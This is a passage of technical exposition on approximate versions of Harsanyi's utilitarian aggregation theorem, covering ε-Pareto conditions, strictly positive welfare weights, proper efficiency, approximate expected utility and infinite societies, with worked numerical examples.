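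The planner's utility runs from −1 to 0, so no violation exceeds 1. A violation of exactly 1 requires x1 = 1 at x and x1 = 0 at y. But the only point of the quarter disc with x1 = 1 is (1, 0), where the individual's utility is 0, the lowest possible. The individual cannot strictly prefer that point to any other point, so ε-Strong Pareto holds.

Now give the individual a positive weight a. The residual before centring is

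e = u0 − au1 = −x1 − ax2.

It is 0 at the origin and −√(1 + a²) at the point (1/√(1 + a²), a/√(1 + a²)) on the arc. The oscillation is therefore at least √(1 + a²), which is greater than 1 for every positive a, so only a weight of zero achieves an oscillation of 1.

In this example, ε equals the planner's whole range, so ε-Semistrong Pareto holds trivially. The difficulty can also arise when ε is a smaller share of the range. Suppose the planner also sets a number t between 0 and 1, independently of x1 and x2. A second individual has utility t, and the planner's utility becomes −x1 + 5t. The range is now 6, but the largest violation is still 1, because raising t benefits both the second individual and the planner. The strict clause still holds at ε = 1. But the oscillation is at least √(1 + a²), whatever weight the second individual has, so no positive a is possible even though ε is only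 a sixth of the range.

The arc's curvature causes the difficulty. When we compare a point on the arc near (1, 0) with the origin, the violation is slightly less than 1, and the shortfall is the unused part of the tolerance.

| Individual's gain | Unused tolerance | Unused tolerance divided by gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.268 |
| 0.1 | 0.00501 | 0.0501 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000500 | 0.00500 |

When the gain is small, the unused tolerance is about half the square of the gain, so it shrinks much faster than the gain. For the oscillation to stay at or below 1, a times the gain must not exceed the unused tolerance. The last column is therefore an upper limit on a, and it falls to zero as the gain does.

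### A condition on limiting ratios

The same argument applies to any number of people. Suppose there are positive weights for which the oscillation of e is at most ε. For any two lotteries x and y,

u0(y) − u0(x) + a1[u1(x) − u1(y)] + ... + aN[uN(x) − uN(y)] ≤ ε.

Take an individual i who gains from the move from y to x. Moving the other terms to the right gives

ai × (i's gain) ≤ unused tolerance + the sum of aj × (j's loss) over all other individuals j,

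where a gain counts as a negative loss. Divide both sides by i's gain. If the unused tolerance and everyone else's losses could become negligible compared with i's gain, then ai could not be positive.

Nascimento's Sequential ε-Strong Pareto rules out this possibility. It has two parts.

(a) ε-Semistrong Pareto holds.

(b) There are no individual i and sequences of lotteries (xn) and (yn) such that ui(xn) > ui(yn) for every n,

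lim inf [uj(xn) − uj(yn)] / [ui(xn) − ui(yn)] ≥ 0 for every other individual j, and

lim inf [u0(yn) − u0(xn) − ε] / [ui(xn) − ui(yn)] ≥ 0.

The limit inferior, or lim inf, is the lowest value that a sequence keeps coming close to, and it equals the ordinary limit if there is one. The numerator in the last line is minus the unused tolerance. Part (b) rules out sequences in which one person gains while the others' losses and the unused tolerance both shrink to zero relative to that gain. The lotteries need not converge. If xn and yn do not change with n, part (b) reduces to the strict clause of ε-Strong Pareto.

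In the quarter disc, let yₙ be the origin and let xₙ be the point on the arc with x₂ = 1/n. The individual gains 1/n, and the last ratio is √(n² − 1) − n, which tends to zero from below. Sequential ε-Strong Pareto therefore fails at ε = 1.

### Proper efficiency

Nascimento compares this condition with proper efficiency, an idea from optimisation with several criteria. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, studied problems such as choosing a system by both its cost and its performance. A point is efficient if no criterion can improve without another getting worse. It is properly efficient if there is also a number M such that, whenever one criterion improves, the gain is at most M times the loss in some other criterion. Geoffrion wanted to exclude points at which a decision maker could obtain arbitrarily large gains in one criterion relative to the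 losses in all the others.

Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker had introduced a notion of proper efficiency in 1950, using derivatives. In their example of an undesirable point, one criterion could gain to first order while the other lost only to second order, as at the corner of the quarter disc. Geoffrion's definition needs no derivatives and excludes more such points. Suppose a move of size t improves one criterion by t² and worsens the other by t³. Both derivatives are zero at t = 0, so the Kuhn–Tucker test does not exclude the point, but Geoffrion's definition does because the ratio of gain to loss is 1/t, which grows without limit as t shrinks.

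Geoffrion proved that a point is properly efficient if it maximises a weighted sum of the criteria with strictly positive weights. The converse holds if the criteria are concave and the set of options is convex.

For Harsanyi's planner, each pair of lotteries x and y gives a list of N + 1 numbers: the violation u0(y) − u0(x) and the N individual gains from moving from y to x. ε-Strong Pareto is an efficiency condition requiring that no pair's list be at least as high as (ε, 0, ..., 0) in every entry and higher in one. The sequential condition adds a limit on ratios like Geoffrion's, but only for gains to individuals. The planner's entry needs no separate limit because, under ε-Semistrong Pareto, the theorem for nonnegative weights implies that the violation exceeds ε by at most the weighted total of the individuals' losses.

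### One inequality for each person

Nascimento's Theorem 5 states that Sequential ε-Strong Pareto holds if and only if some weighted sum with every ai strictly positive is within ε/2 of the planner's utility. The theorem applies to any convex set of options and any expected-utility functions. The "if" direction follows from the inequality for i's gain.

To prove the other direction, fix an individual i and look for nonnegative weights, including a weight a0 for the planner, such that ai is positive and

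a0[u0(y) − u0(x) − ε] + a1[u1(x) − u1(y)] + ... + aN[uN(x) − uN(y)] ≤ 0 for all x and y.

The proof reuses the game from the earlier minimax proof, with the left-hand side as the payment. The player who picks the weights must now choose a_i between 1/n and 1, and every other weight between 0 and 1. These weights form a compact set, so the minimax theorem applies even if the set of lotteries is not compact.

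Suppose that for every n the opponent could find a pair (xn, yn) that gives a positive payment under all permitted weights. We can use three choices of weights to work out what such pairs would be like.

- If every weight except ai is zero, a positive payment means that i strictly gains.
- If ai = 1/n, aj = 1 and the other weights are zero, then j's loss is less than 1/n of i's gain.
- If ai = 1/n, a0 = 1 and the other weights are zero, then the unused tolerance is less than 1/n of i's gain.

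As n grows, these pairs form exactly the sequences that part (b) rules out. So for some n the opponent cannot guarantee a positive payoff, and by compactness some weights satisfy the inequality with ai at least 1/n. Dividing the inequality by ai makes that weight 1.

This step gives one inequality for each person, and the planner's weight may be zero in some of them. For example, if Erin and Frank want opposite locations for a bus stop, giving them equal weights makes the left-hand side zero even when the planner's weight is zero. The theorem for nonnegative weights gives one more inequality, in which the planner's weight is 1. Adding all N + 1 inequalities gives every individual and the planner a total weight of at least 1. Dividing by the planner's total gives positive weights for which the oscillation of e is at most ε, and centring gives the distance ε/2. Geoffrion also obtained positive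 weights by adding one inequality for each criterion.

The theorem for nonnegative weights also gives an equivalent condition without sequences. All-positive weights exist at tolerance ε if and only if there is a number c > 0 such that

u0(x) − u0(y) ≥ c × (the sum of the individuals' gains from y to x) − ε

whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y. If positive weights exist, the smallest of them can serve as c. Conversely, if the inequality holds, a planner with utility u0 − c(u1 + ... + uN) satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto and so has nonnegative weights. Adding c to each of them gives positive weights for the original planner. The planner must therefore credit unanimous gains at some fixed rate, apart from the tolerance ε. In the quarter disc, no rate is low enough for the smallest gains.

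### Why finitely many prizes avoid the problem

Nascimento's Theorem 6 covers lotteries over finitely many prizes. In that case ε-Strong Pareto is enough, and the sequential condition follows from it.

To see why, take the list of N + 1 numbers for each pair of lotteries and subtract ε from the first entry. The nonnegative multiples of the resulting lists form a cone. Under ε-Strong Pareto, the cone contains no list with nonnegative entries except the list of zeros. A failure of part (b) would produce a sequence of lists in the cone that, after rescaling, converges to a nonzero list with nonnegative entries. With finitely many prizes, finitely many lists generate the cone, so it is closed and would contain this limit. The limit would then be a multiple of the resulting list for some pair of lotteries, and that pair would violate ε-Strong Pareto.

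The cone for the quarter disc is not closed, because its directions approach one in which the individual gains and the planner uses the whole tolerance, but no pair of options has exactly that direction. *Approximate Proper Efficiency in Vector Optimization via Benson's Approach* (Nguyen, 2023) proves more generally that an approximately efficient point is approximately properly efficient if and only if the closure of a cone like this one contains no direction of improvement.

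Replacing the arc with straight edges restores a positive weight. If the corners are the origin and points spaced at equal angles θ along the arc, starting at (1, 0), the largest weight compatible with ε = 1 is tan(θ/2). When θ is 90 degrees, the options form a triangle and this limit is 1. The limit falls to about 0.087 when θ is 10 degrees and about 0.0087 when θ is one degree. Theorem 6 guarantees a positive weight for every such polygon, but the weight can be very small if there are many prizes.

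An analyst can check whether everyone can have a positive weight by solving one more linear programme. It fixes M − m at its minimum and maximises a number s that is at most 1 and no larger than any weight. If the maximum is positive, everyone can have a positive weight without loss of fit. This check is useful because a solver may return a zero weight even when positive weights fit equally well. For Erin and Frank, the weights 0 and α achieve the least distance, but so do 1 and 1 + α.

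### What positivity costs

Suppose that every individual's utility is bounded and that some nonnegative weights give an oscillation of at most ε. Raising every weight by a small amount η subtracts η(u1 + ... + uN) from e. The new oscillation is therefore at most

ε + η × (the sum of the individuals' oscillations).

Since η can be as small as we like, positive weights can come arbitrarily close to the smallest ε achievable with nonnegative weights, though they may not reach it. For a million people whose utilities all run from 0 to 1, adding 10⁻⁸ to each weight increases ε by at most 0.01. In the quarter disc, a weight of 0.1 raises the required ε from 1 to about 1.005.

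Geoffrion also found that, for continuous concave criteria on a closed convex set, the outcome of every improperly efficient point is a limit of outcomes of properly efficient points.

Finance has a close parallel. Arbitrage is a trade that cannot lose money and might make some. In Acciaio, Backhoff-Veraguas and Pammer (2022), *Quantitative Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, traders pay a cost of ε per unit of portfolio size. The theorem is roughly that no arbitrage remains after this cost if and only if one can give every possible event a positive probability while keeping expected price changes within ε. These positive probabilities correspond to the positive weights on people.

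One example from Acciaio and colleagues has two assets. The first always rises by ε, while the second either stays the same or rises by 1. A trader who buys k units of the first and one of the second holds a portfolio of size √(k² + 1). If the second asset stays the same, the trader's result after costs is ε(k − √(k² + 1)), a loss that shrinks to zero as k grows. If it rises, the trader gains almost 1. No single portfolio is an arbitrage after costs, but the sequence of portfolios approaches one, and no suitable positive probabilities exist. Acciaio and colleagues prove that the simple and sequential conditions can differ only at a single critical value of ε. They don't differ at all if the size of a portfolio is the sum of its absolute holdings, a measure whose unit ball has flat faces instead of a curved surface.

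In Harsanyi's setting, unbounded utilities can make the two conditions differ at every positive ε. Suppose Iris cares only about whether the town has a park, with utility 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Jack cares only about his expected income, and the lotteries can include any sum of money. The planner shares Iris's utility, so u0 = u1. Whenever Iris and Jack both find x at least as good as y, so does the planner, and ε-Strong Pareto holds for every ε above zero. But any positive weight on Jack makes the weighted sum unbounded while the planner's utility stays between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is infinite.

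The sequential condition fails at every ε, as the following example shows. Let yn be the option with no park and no money, and let xn be the option with no park and n dollars for Jack. Iris is indifferent between them, and the unused tolerance is always ε. Jack's gain grows without limit as n increases, so the ratio ε/n tends to zero.

This failure can occur with or without a polygon, since finitely many linear inequalities can also describe an unbounded set. Nguyen proves that in linear problems, for a given nonzero tolerance, either all approximately efficient points are properly approximately efficient or none are, as in Iris and Jack's case.

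If payments to Jack cannot exceed K dollars, his weight can be anything up to ε/K. Positive weights are also possible without a cap if a third person, Kim, pays whatever Jack receives and cares only about that payment. If Jack and Kim have equal weights, their weighted utilities cancel, leaving the planner's utility unchanged.

### How little a positive weight can mean

Nascimento's Example 7, adapted from Weymark, has bounded utilities and lotteries over three prizes. Suppose a town can build a tram line, a bridge or nothing. Gita wants the tram and is indifferent between the bridge and nothing. Hugo would prefer that the town build nothing, and he is indifferent between the tram and the bridge.

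| Prize | Gita (u1) | Hugo (u2) | Planner (u0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner's utility equals Gita's, so Semistrong Pareto holds exactly. Strong Pareto fails because Gita is indifferent between nothing and the bridge and Hugo strictly prefers nothing to the bridge, yet the planner is indifferent. ε-Strong Pareto nevertheless holds for every positive ε. Weights of 1 on Gita and a2 on Hugo give an oscillation of a2, so any positive a2 up to ε satisfies the condition.

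So however small ε is, a planner who ignores Hugo can pass the test. The nearby weighted sum gives Hugo a positive weight, but the residual cancels his contribution. Even a planner who adopted the weighted sum would seldom act on Hugo's wishes. With ε = 0.01 and a weight of 0.01, Hugo's preference could change the ranking of two lotteries only if their chances of a tram differed by at most one percentage point.

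D'Aspremont and Mongin remark that positive weights for everyone might still be morally insufficient. They obtain equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, which requires the social ranking to stay the same when individuals exchange utility levels. This condition involves comparing different assignments of utilities to people, so it goes beyond a single fixed profile.

Within a single profile, an analyst can require every weight to be at least some chosen number c. By the same argument as for the condition without sequences, the smallest possible oscillation is then the least upper bound of

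u0(y) − u0(x) + c × (the sum of the individuals' gains from y to x)

over pairs for which everyone finds x at least as good as y. For the spiteful council, this is 0.2 + c for any c up to 1. A minimum weight of 0.1 on each resident raises the required ε from 0.2 to 0.3, and a minimum of 0.5 raises it to 0.7. Like a penalty on large weights, such a minimum depends on how the analyst scales each person's utility.

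### Whether observation can refute the condition

The ratios in part (b) can be interpreted in terms of preferences if everyone has a best and a worst option. If each person's utility is set to 0 at their worst option and 1 at their best, utilities are probabilities that interviews can reveal. But Nascimento notes that refuting the sequential condition in this way typically requires infinitely many checks.

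Theorem 6 explains why. Suppose an analyst knows everyone's utilities for a finite set of lotteries and treats these lotteries as prizes. If ε-Strong Pareto holds among their mixtures, there are positive weights that fit all of them within ε/2. The data are then compatible with the sequential condition, whatever is true of lotteries outside the set. In the quarter disc, an analyst who examined the origin and points on the arc one degree apart would still find that a weight of 0.0087 works at ε = 1. Adding more points would lower this weight but never reduce it to zero.

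## Adjusting the bound when a case departs from the theorem

Nascimento's theorems concern a planner who follows expected utility exactly, respects every unanimous preference, however slight, and serves a finite society. Actual planners may ignore small gains, act when most people agree, or follow expected utility only approximately. Short derivations give an adjusted bound for each of these three cases. A society that includes all future generations may be infinite, and the bound can then fail altogether.

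### When everyone must gain by a margin

Suppose a planner follows unanimity only when each individual i gains at least a margin εi, which is zero or positive:

if ui(x) ≥ ui(y) + εi for every individual i, then u0(x) ≥ u0(y).

Nascimento describes this condition as a dual version of ε-Semistrong Pareto. The tolerance now lies in the individuals' utilities, and the planner makes no exceptions once everyone gains enough. For lotteries over finitely many prizes, a version of Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, gives nonnegative weights for which

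oscillation of e ≤ a1ε1 + ... + aNεN,

where e is again u0 − a1u1 − ... − aNuN. Some weighted sum is therefore within half of the right-hand side of the planner's utility.

Linear programming shows where the inequality comes from. Suppose that at least one pair of lotteries gives everyone the margin, and look for the largest value of u0(y) − u0(x) among such pairs. For any nonnegative weights,

u0(y) − u0(x) + the sum of the terms ai[ui(x) − ui(y) − εi] = e(y) − e(x) − (a1ε1 + ... + aNεN).

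The largest value of the right-hand side over all pairs is the oscillation of e minus the weighted total of the margins. By duality, the smallest such value any weights achieve equals the planner's largest loss among the pairs that give everyone the margin. The planner's condition makes that loss zero or less, so the bound follows. Conversely, if everyone gains the margin, the weighted gains total at least a1ε1 + ... + aNεN, and e can reduce that total by at most its oscillation.

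The fund that adds a bonus of 0.1 for splitting its grant equally meets the condition when Ann and Ben each have a margin of 1/12 of a grant. With weights of 0.6, e is −0.1 when one applicant gets everything and 0 for the other two prizes, so its oscillation is 0.1, which equals 0.6/12 + 0.6/12.

No common margin smaller than 1/12 is enough. Let x be a coin toss for the whole grant, and let y give nothing with probability s and otherwise split the grant equally. Each applicant gains s/2 when y is replaced by x, but the fund prefers y by 0.1 − 0.6s. This difference stays positive until s reaches 1/6, where each applicant's gain is 1/12.

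The bound contains the weights because each margin is in the units of one person's utility, and the weight ai converts it into the planner's units. Rescaling Ann's utility doesn't change the product of her margin and her weight. But the size of a margin means little by itself. The fund also meets the condition if Ann's margin is zero and Ben's is 1/6, or with any other margins that add up to at least 1/6. To call one set of margins more lenient than another, an analyst has to compare a gain for Ann with a gain for Ben. Nascimento therefore prefers ε-Semistrong Pareto, whose tolerance is already in the planner's units.

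A margin also does not improve the bound if the person has zero weight. The spiteful council, with utility u1 − 0.2u2, meets the condition if the swimmer's margin is 0.2, because the swimmer's gain then outweighs the most the council can lose from the reader's gain. A margin for the reader alone never works, because the library gives the reader the largest possible gain and the council still prefers building nothing.

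The condition rules nothing out if no pair of lotteries gives everyone the margin. Ann and Ben cannot both gain more than half a grant, so the condition never applies when the margins are 0.6. Even a malevolent fund with u0 = −u1 − u2 satisfies it. Farkas' lemma still supplies weights. With a weight of 5 for each applicant, for example, the oscillation of e and the weighted total of the margins both equal 6. But the fund's own utility oscillates by only 1, so a constant fits it far better. An analyst should check that some pair gives everyone the margin, and compare the bound with the planner's own oscillation.

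### When most people agree, but not all

Unanimity is rare in a large society, so a planner may want to act when all but a few people agree. Suppose the planner must find lottery x at least as good as lottery y whenever all individuals but one do. If the individual utilities and the constant function are linearly independent, only a planner who is indifferent between all lotteries can obey this rule.

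The proof applies the exact theorem once for each individual j, leaving j out. The planner must agree whenever all the individuals other than j agree, so u0 is a weighted sum of their utilities, and j has weight zero. Linear independence makes the weights unique, so they are the same whichever j is left out. Every weight is therefore zero, and u0 is constant.

The same thing can happen without linear independence. Suppose three residents rank a pool, a library and a museum as follows.

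| Resident | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pool | Library | Museum |
| 2 | Library | Museum | Pool |
| 3 | Museum | Pool | Library |

Two of the three residents prefer the pool to the library, two prefer the library to the museum, and two prefer the museum to the pool. A planner who follows each of these majorities must be indifferent between all three buildings. The conflict disappears if two of the residents have the same utility function. A planner who adopts that function respects every agreement between two residents, because at least one resident in any pair has it.

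A planner can still approximately respect near-unanimity. Let w be a weighted sum of the individual utilities ui with nonnegative weights ai, and suppose that all but k people find x at least as good as y. Only the k dissenters can make w(y) exceed w(x), and each adds at most ai times the oscillation of ui to the difference w(y) − w(x). This difference is therefore at most the sum of the k largest such products. If the planner's utility is within ε/2 of w, the planner's utility for y exceeds that for x by at most ε plus that sum.

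For example, take 100 people with weights of 0.01 and utilities that run from 0 to 1. Five dissenters can lower the weighted sum by at most 0.05. No planner whose utility has a range of 1 can have a smaller tolerance in a town where each of the 100 residents wants a different building and the town can build any combination. Adding or removing five buildings leaves 95 residents indifferent, so it can change the planner's utility by no more than the tolerance for five dissenters. Twenty such steps are enough to get from any combination to any other, so the tolerance must be at least 1/20.

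The limit depends on how much the dissenters stand to lose, which a head count does not measure. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, study a criterion that comes close to a head count. A consumer's compensating variation is the payment that, taken from them after a price change, would leave them as well off as before. A change passes if the median of these payments is zero or more, so at least half of consumers do not lose. They prove that the resulting social preference violates Harsanyi's axiom and has no utilitarian representation. They still see advantages in the median, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean and requires no comparison of utilities between people. Their defence of it applies a Pareto condition to the probabilities with which people choose options, instead of to a social ranking.

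### When the planner nearly follows expected utility

Suppose next that the planner's utility does not quite preserve mixtures. For some number η, and for all lotteries x and y and every λ between 0 and 1,

|u0(λx + (1 − λ)y) − λu0(x) − (1 − λ)u0(y)| ≤ η.

For example, a council that likes certainty might add 0.01 to the expected utility of every sure prize. A mixture of two sure prizes doesn't get this bonus, so η is 0.01.

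The value of η depends on which utility function is used to represent the planner's ranking. For example, cubing a positive utility keeps the ranking but creates mixing errors. The analyst should therefore look for a utility function that represents the ranking with the smallest possible errors relative to the function's range.

With m prizes, repeated halving finds a nearby expected-utility function. Let v be the expected-utility function that agrees with u0 at every prize. A lottery over two prizes is a single mixture, so u0 and v differ there by at most η. A lottery over four prizes is a mixture of two lotteries over two prizes each. The outer mixture adds an error of at most η to the errors inside, which makes at most 2η. Eight prizes need one more mixture, and in general the difference is at most

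δ = ⌈log2 m⌉η,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Now suppose that u0 satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto and that every individual follows expected utility. Whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y,

v(x) ≥ u0(x) − δ ≥ u0(y) − ε − δ ≥ v(y) − ε − 2δ.

So v satisfies the condition with ε + 2δ in place of ε. The theorem for nonnegative weights then gives a weighted sum within ε/2 + δ of v. Since u0 is within δ of v, that sum is within ε/2 + 2δ of u0. With four prizes, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.025 + 0.04 = 0.065.

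The reference-lottery test for ε also becomes less exact, because it relies on mixtures. If a pair passes the test at ε, the violation is at most ε times the reference gap, plus 2(1 + ε)η.

### How large the mixing term must be

Mathematicians have studied this kind of error since Hyers and Ulam introduced ε-convex functions, which may violate the convexity inequality by at most ε. If a planner with utility function u0 nearly follows expected utility, both u0 and −u0 are η-convex. *A sandwich theorem and Hyers-Ulam stability of affine functions* (Nikodem and Wasowicz, 1995) treated affine functions directly. According to the sandwich theorem for affine functions, as stated in *Separation by Jensen and affine stochastic processes* (Kotrys and Nikodem, 2018), an affine function fits between a concave function and any convex function that lies above it. The geometric proof for weights of any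 sign used the same fact to obtain its flat surface.

*Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants* (Dilworth, Howard and Roberts, 2018) gives the largest value that an approximately convex function can reach if it is zero at every corner of a simplex. Applying this result to u0 − v and v − u0 bounds the difference between the planner's utility and v. An interviewer who can test only even-chance mixtures gets a weaker bound, which also requires the planner's utility to be bounded. This weaker bound follows from *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and Estimating the Size of Convex Hulls* (Dilworth, Howard and Roberts, 1998). All the bounds in the table are multiples of η.

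| Number of prizes | Repeated halving | Best constant, all mixtures | Limit from even chances alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.4 | 5.125 |

Repeated halving thus gives the best constant when the number of prizes is a power of two, and otherwise exceeds it by less than 1. The function that reaches the best constant is concave, so its value at a mixture is at least the average of the values being mixed, and it exceeds that average by at most η. The function therefore describes a possible planner who nearly follows expected utility.

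An example using entropy shows that the logarithm in the bound is unavoidable. The entropy of a lottery, −p1log2p1 − ... − pmlog2pm, measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is concave, and the 2018 paper proves that it violates the convexity inequality by at most 1. Suppose a planner enjoys suspense, and their utility is η times the entropy. This utility is zero at each prize and η log2m at the lottery that gives all m prizes equal chances. At that lottery, every expected-utility function equals the average of its values at the prizes, so it must differ from the planner's utility by at least half of η log2m at some lottery.

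With infinitely many prizes, this planner is infinitely far from every expected-utility function, even though no mixing error exceeds η. *On the size of approximately convex sets in normed spaces* similarly shows that in every infinite-dimensional normed space, some approximately convex function is infinitely far from all convex functions.

Errors that shrink quickly as lotteries become more similar are much less harmful. *On approximately convex and affine functions* (Goswami and Páles, 2020) studies functions on an interval when the error permitted in the convexity inequality depends on a power p of the distance between the points. If p is zero, the error is constant, and the function is convex up to a remainder of at most half that error. If p is greater than 2, only exactly convex functions satisfy the inequality. Applying this second result to u0 and −u0 along every line segment in the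 set of lotteries shows that a planner with such small errors follows expected utility exactly.

### Replacing the number of prizes with the number of people

The term 2δ grows with the number of prizes because the derivation uses unanimity only after finding an expected-utility function. Using unanimity from the start gives a better bound, also by elementary steps.

Take any finite list of lotteries, treat them as prizes, and fit a weighted sum to the planner's utilities for them. By linear programming, the distance is half the largest gap between two averages of those utilities, where everyone finds the average lottery x at least as good as the average lottery y. As in the earlier programme, the two averages need to involve at most N + 2 of the listed lotteries between them, so neither involves more than N + 1. By repeated halving, each average of utilities is within ⌈log2(N + 1)⌉η of the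 planner's utility for the average lottery itself. Since u0(y) − u0(x) is at most ε, the distance is at most

ε/2 + ⌈log2(N + 1)⌉η.

The bound holds for every finite list, and the limiting argument in Nascimento's proof for general sets of options extends it to all lotteries. For two residents and 1,000 prizes, its second term is 2η, compared with 20η in the previous bound.

This bound holds even with infinitely many prizes. It is consistent with the entropy example because a planner who enjoys suspense in that example must violate unanimity by unlimited amounts. For any lottery over many prizes, some lottery over at most N + 1 of them gives every individual the same expected utility but has entropy of at most log2(N + 1).

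If the individuals also follow expected utility only nearly, the margins from the first case return. Suppose that ui is within δi of an expected-utility function vi. An advantage of 2δi in vi guarantees that ui does not favour the other lottery. So if the planner follows expected utility and satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto, the planner respects unanimity among the functions vi, up to ε, when everyone has a margin of 2δi. With finitely many prizes, the argument for margins then gives nonnegative weights for which u0 is within

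ε/2 + a1δ1 + ... + aNδN

of a weighted sum of the vi. Replacing each vi with ui adds the weighted total of the δi once more. Errors by the individuals are therefore harder to handle than errors by the planner, since their effect depends on the weights.

### Expected utility for small changes only

A planner can also resemble an expected-utility maximiser in every small comparison without being close to one overall. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) study this possibility in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*. They start with a single ranking of the prospects a person might face, which applies to everyone and already includes comparisons between people. Their axioms then determine the social ranking, without requiring either ranking to follow expected utility.

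They call a utility function U locally expectational at a lottery p if there is a utility function on prizes, up, such that for every lottery q,

U(p + t(q − p)) = [expected value of up at p + t(q − p)] + o(t).

The term o(t) is an error that becomes negligible compared with t as t shrinks to zero. Different lotteries p may need different functions u_p.

Suppose that a lottery gives a good prize with probability q and a bad one otherwise, and that its utility is q². Near q = 0.5, the expected-utility function q − 0.25 is an excellent approximation. At q = 0.51, it gives 0.26 when the true utility is 0.2601, but at q = 1, it gives 0.75 when the true utility is 1. The nearest expected-utility function over the whole range is q − 1/8, at a distance of 1/8. If the utility is q¹⁰⁰ instead, an expected-utility function can still approximate it well near any given q, but the distance over the whole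 range rises to about 0.47, only slightly less than the distance of 0.5 from the constant function 0.5.

McCarthy and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.5 that, for a fixed population, the ranking of individual prospects has a locally expectational utility if and only if the social ranking does. If uL is the local utility for individuals at a social lottery L, then the sum of uL over all individuals is a local utility for society at L. They call this "local expected total utility". Theorem 5.7 extends the result to populations of varying size, with an extra linearity condition on the chance of not existing and a possible exception where nobody exists.

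These theorems limit the error only as a change in the lottery shrinks, so they don't bound the distance between the planner's utility and one fixed weighted sum. In an example from the same paper, with two people and a locally expectational individual utility, the resulting social ranking values a sure distribution at three quarters of the worse-off person's welfare plus one quarter of the better-off person's. If welfare runs from 0 to 1, the distributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are worth 1/4 each, while (½, ½) is worth 1/2. Any weighted sum of the two welfare levels, plus a constant, gives (½, ½) the average of its values at the other two distributions, so it misses at least one of the three values by 1/8 or more. In the example itself, welfare can be any real number, and the distance is infinite.

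Conversely, a small global error does not imply local expected utility. The council that adds 0.01 to every sure prize is always within 0.01 of expected utility, but its utility drops by about 0.01 as soon as a sure prize becomes even slightly risky, and no local utility can match that drop.

### When the society is infinite

*Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems* (Zhou, 1997) extends the exact theorem to general societies, including infinite ones. Pareto Indifference holds if and only if the planner's utility is a linear aggregation of the individual utilities. If the Pareto condition also covers preferences, the aggregation is nonnegative. Under some regularity conditions, the aggregation is an integral, which can spread weight over a continuum of people so that no single person has positive weight.

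However, a linear aggregation need not be a weighted sum. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) obtains a linear transformation of the individual utilities for infinite populations, but a sum only for finite ones.

An example with infinitely many generations shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each option gives every generation a utility between 0 and 1, these utilities converge over time, and the planner's utility is their limit. If every generation finds x at least as good as y, so does the planner, and ε is zero. The limit is also a linear aggregation.

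Suppose we fit the planner's utility with a weighted sum a1u1 + a2u2 + ..., where the weights have a finite total. If every generation has utility 0, e is 0. If the first n generations have utility 0 and all later ones have utility 1, the planner's utility is 1, but the weighted sum is the total of the weights after the first n, which approaches 0 as n grows. So e comes arbitrarily close to 1, and its oscillation is at least 1 whatever the weights are. The nearest weighted sum is the constant ½, at a distance of ½, so the bound ε/2, which would be zero, fails.

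The example shows where the proof for finite societies fails. For any finite set of options, a weight of 1 on a sufficiently late generation fits the planner's utility arbitrarily closely. As the set grows, this weight must move to later generations, so each generation's weight tends to zero and no weight remains in the limit. In a finite society, the single bound on the weights in Nascimento's proof prevents this.

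If the set of options is compact and the utilities are continuous, the minimax theorem still applies. It gives weighted sums, each with weights on finitely many people, whose distance from the planner's utility is as close as we like to half the largest violation. But there may be no weighted sum at exactly this distance.

Suppose, for instance, that the options are points (s, t) in a square with sides from 0 to 1, that individual i has utility s + t/i for i = 1, 2, 3, ..., and that the planner has utility s. Unanimity holds exactly. Putting a weight of 1 on individual i alone gives a distance of 1/(2i), which approaches 0 as i grows. But no weighted sum with nonnegative weights equals s, because every positive weight adds a positive multiple of t.

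Nascimento suspects that the approach extends to Zhou's setting. For ε-Semistrong Pareto and lotteries over a compact metric space, Nascimento suggests using methods of best approximation in normed spaces to look for the point nearest to u0 in a closed convex set. This would require further assumptions on the set of individual utilities, such as compactness. In the square, adding a person with utility s makes this set compact and supplies the missing weighted sum.

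Compactness may not be enough if some people care very little about the options. Dividing individual i's utility in the square by i changes nobody's preferences, but the utilities then shrink towards zero as i grows, so adding someone who is indifferent between all options makes the set compact. But still no weighted sum equals s, and the approximations require a weight of i on individual i, which grows without limit. A general theorem would therefore also need some control over the scale of the utilities or the size of the weights.

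## When people disagree about probabilities

Everyone has so far agreed on the probabilities in each lottery. Many public decisions instead depend on events whose chances people judge differently, such as a flood or the result of a vote. An option of this kind is called an act. It assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, and that consequence may itself be a lottery with known probabilities. If there are S states, person i's utility for an act x is

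ui(x) = μi(1)vi(x(1)) + ... + μi(S)vi(x(S)),

where x(s) is the consequence in state s, μi(s) is the probability that person i gives to that state, and vi is an expected-utility function on consequences. We can call μi the person's beliefs and vi their tastes.

Acts can be mixed state by state, and each ui preserves these mixtures, so the theorem for nonnegative weights still applies. A planner who satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto over all acts has a utility within ε/2 of a weighted sum of u1, ..., uN, where ui is person i's expected utility under their own beliefs. But the planner is also supposed to be rational in the same way as everyone else, with one set of beliefs μ0 and one set of tastes v0. A weighted sum of several people's expected utilities rarely has that form.

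### How exact unanimity creates a dictator

Mongin proved in 1998 that these two demands can force the planner to adopt one individual's tastes and beliefs. As Nascimento states the result, this happens under Semistrong Pareto when individuals' beliefs are linearly independent and their tastes are linearly independent of one another and of the constant function.

A short argument shows why. By the exact theorem, u0 is a weighted sum of the ui with nonnegative weights ai. Take two acts that differ only in state s, where one gives the consequence c and the other gives d. Then

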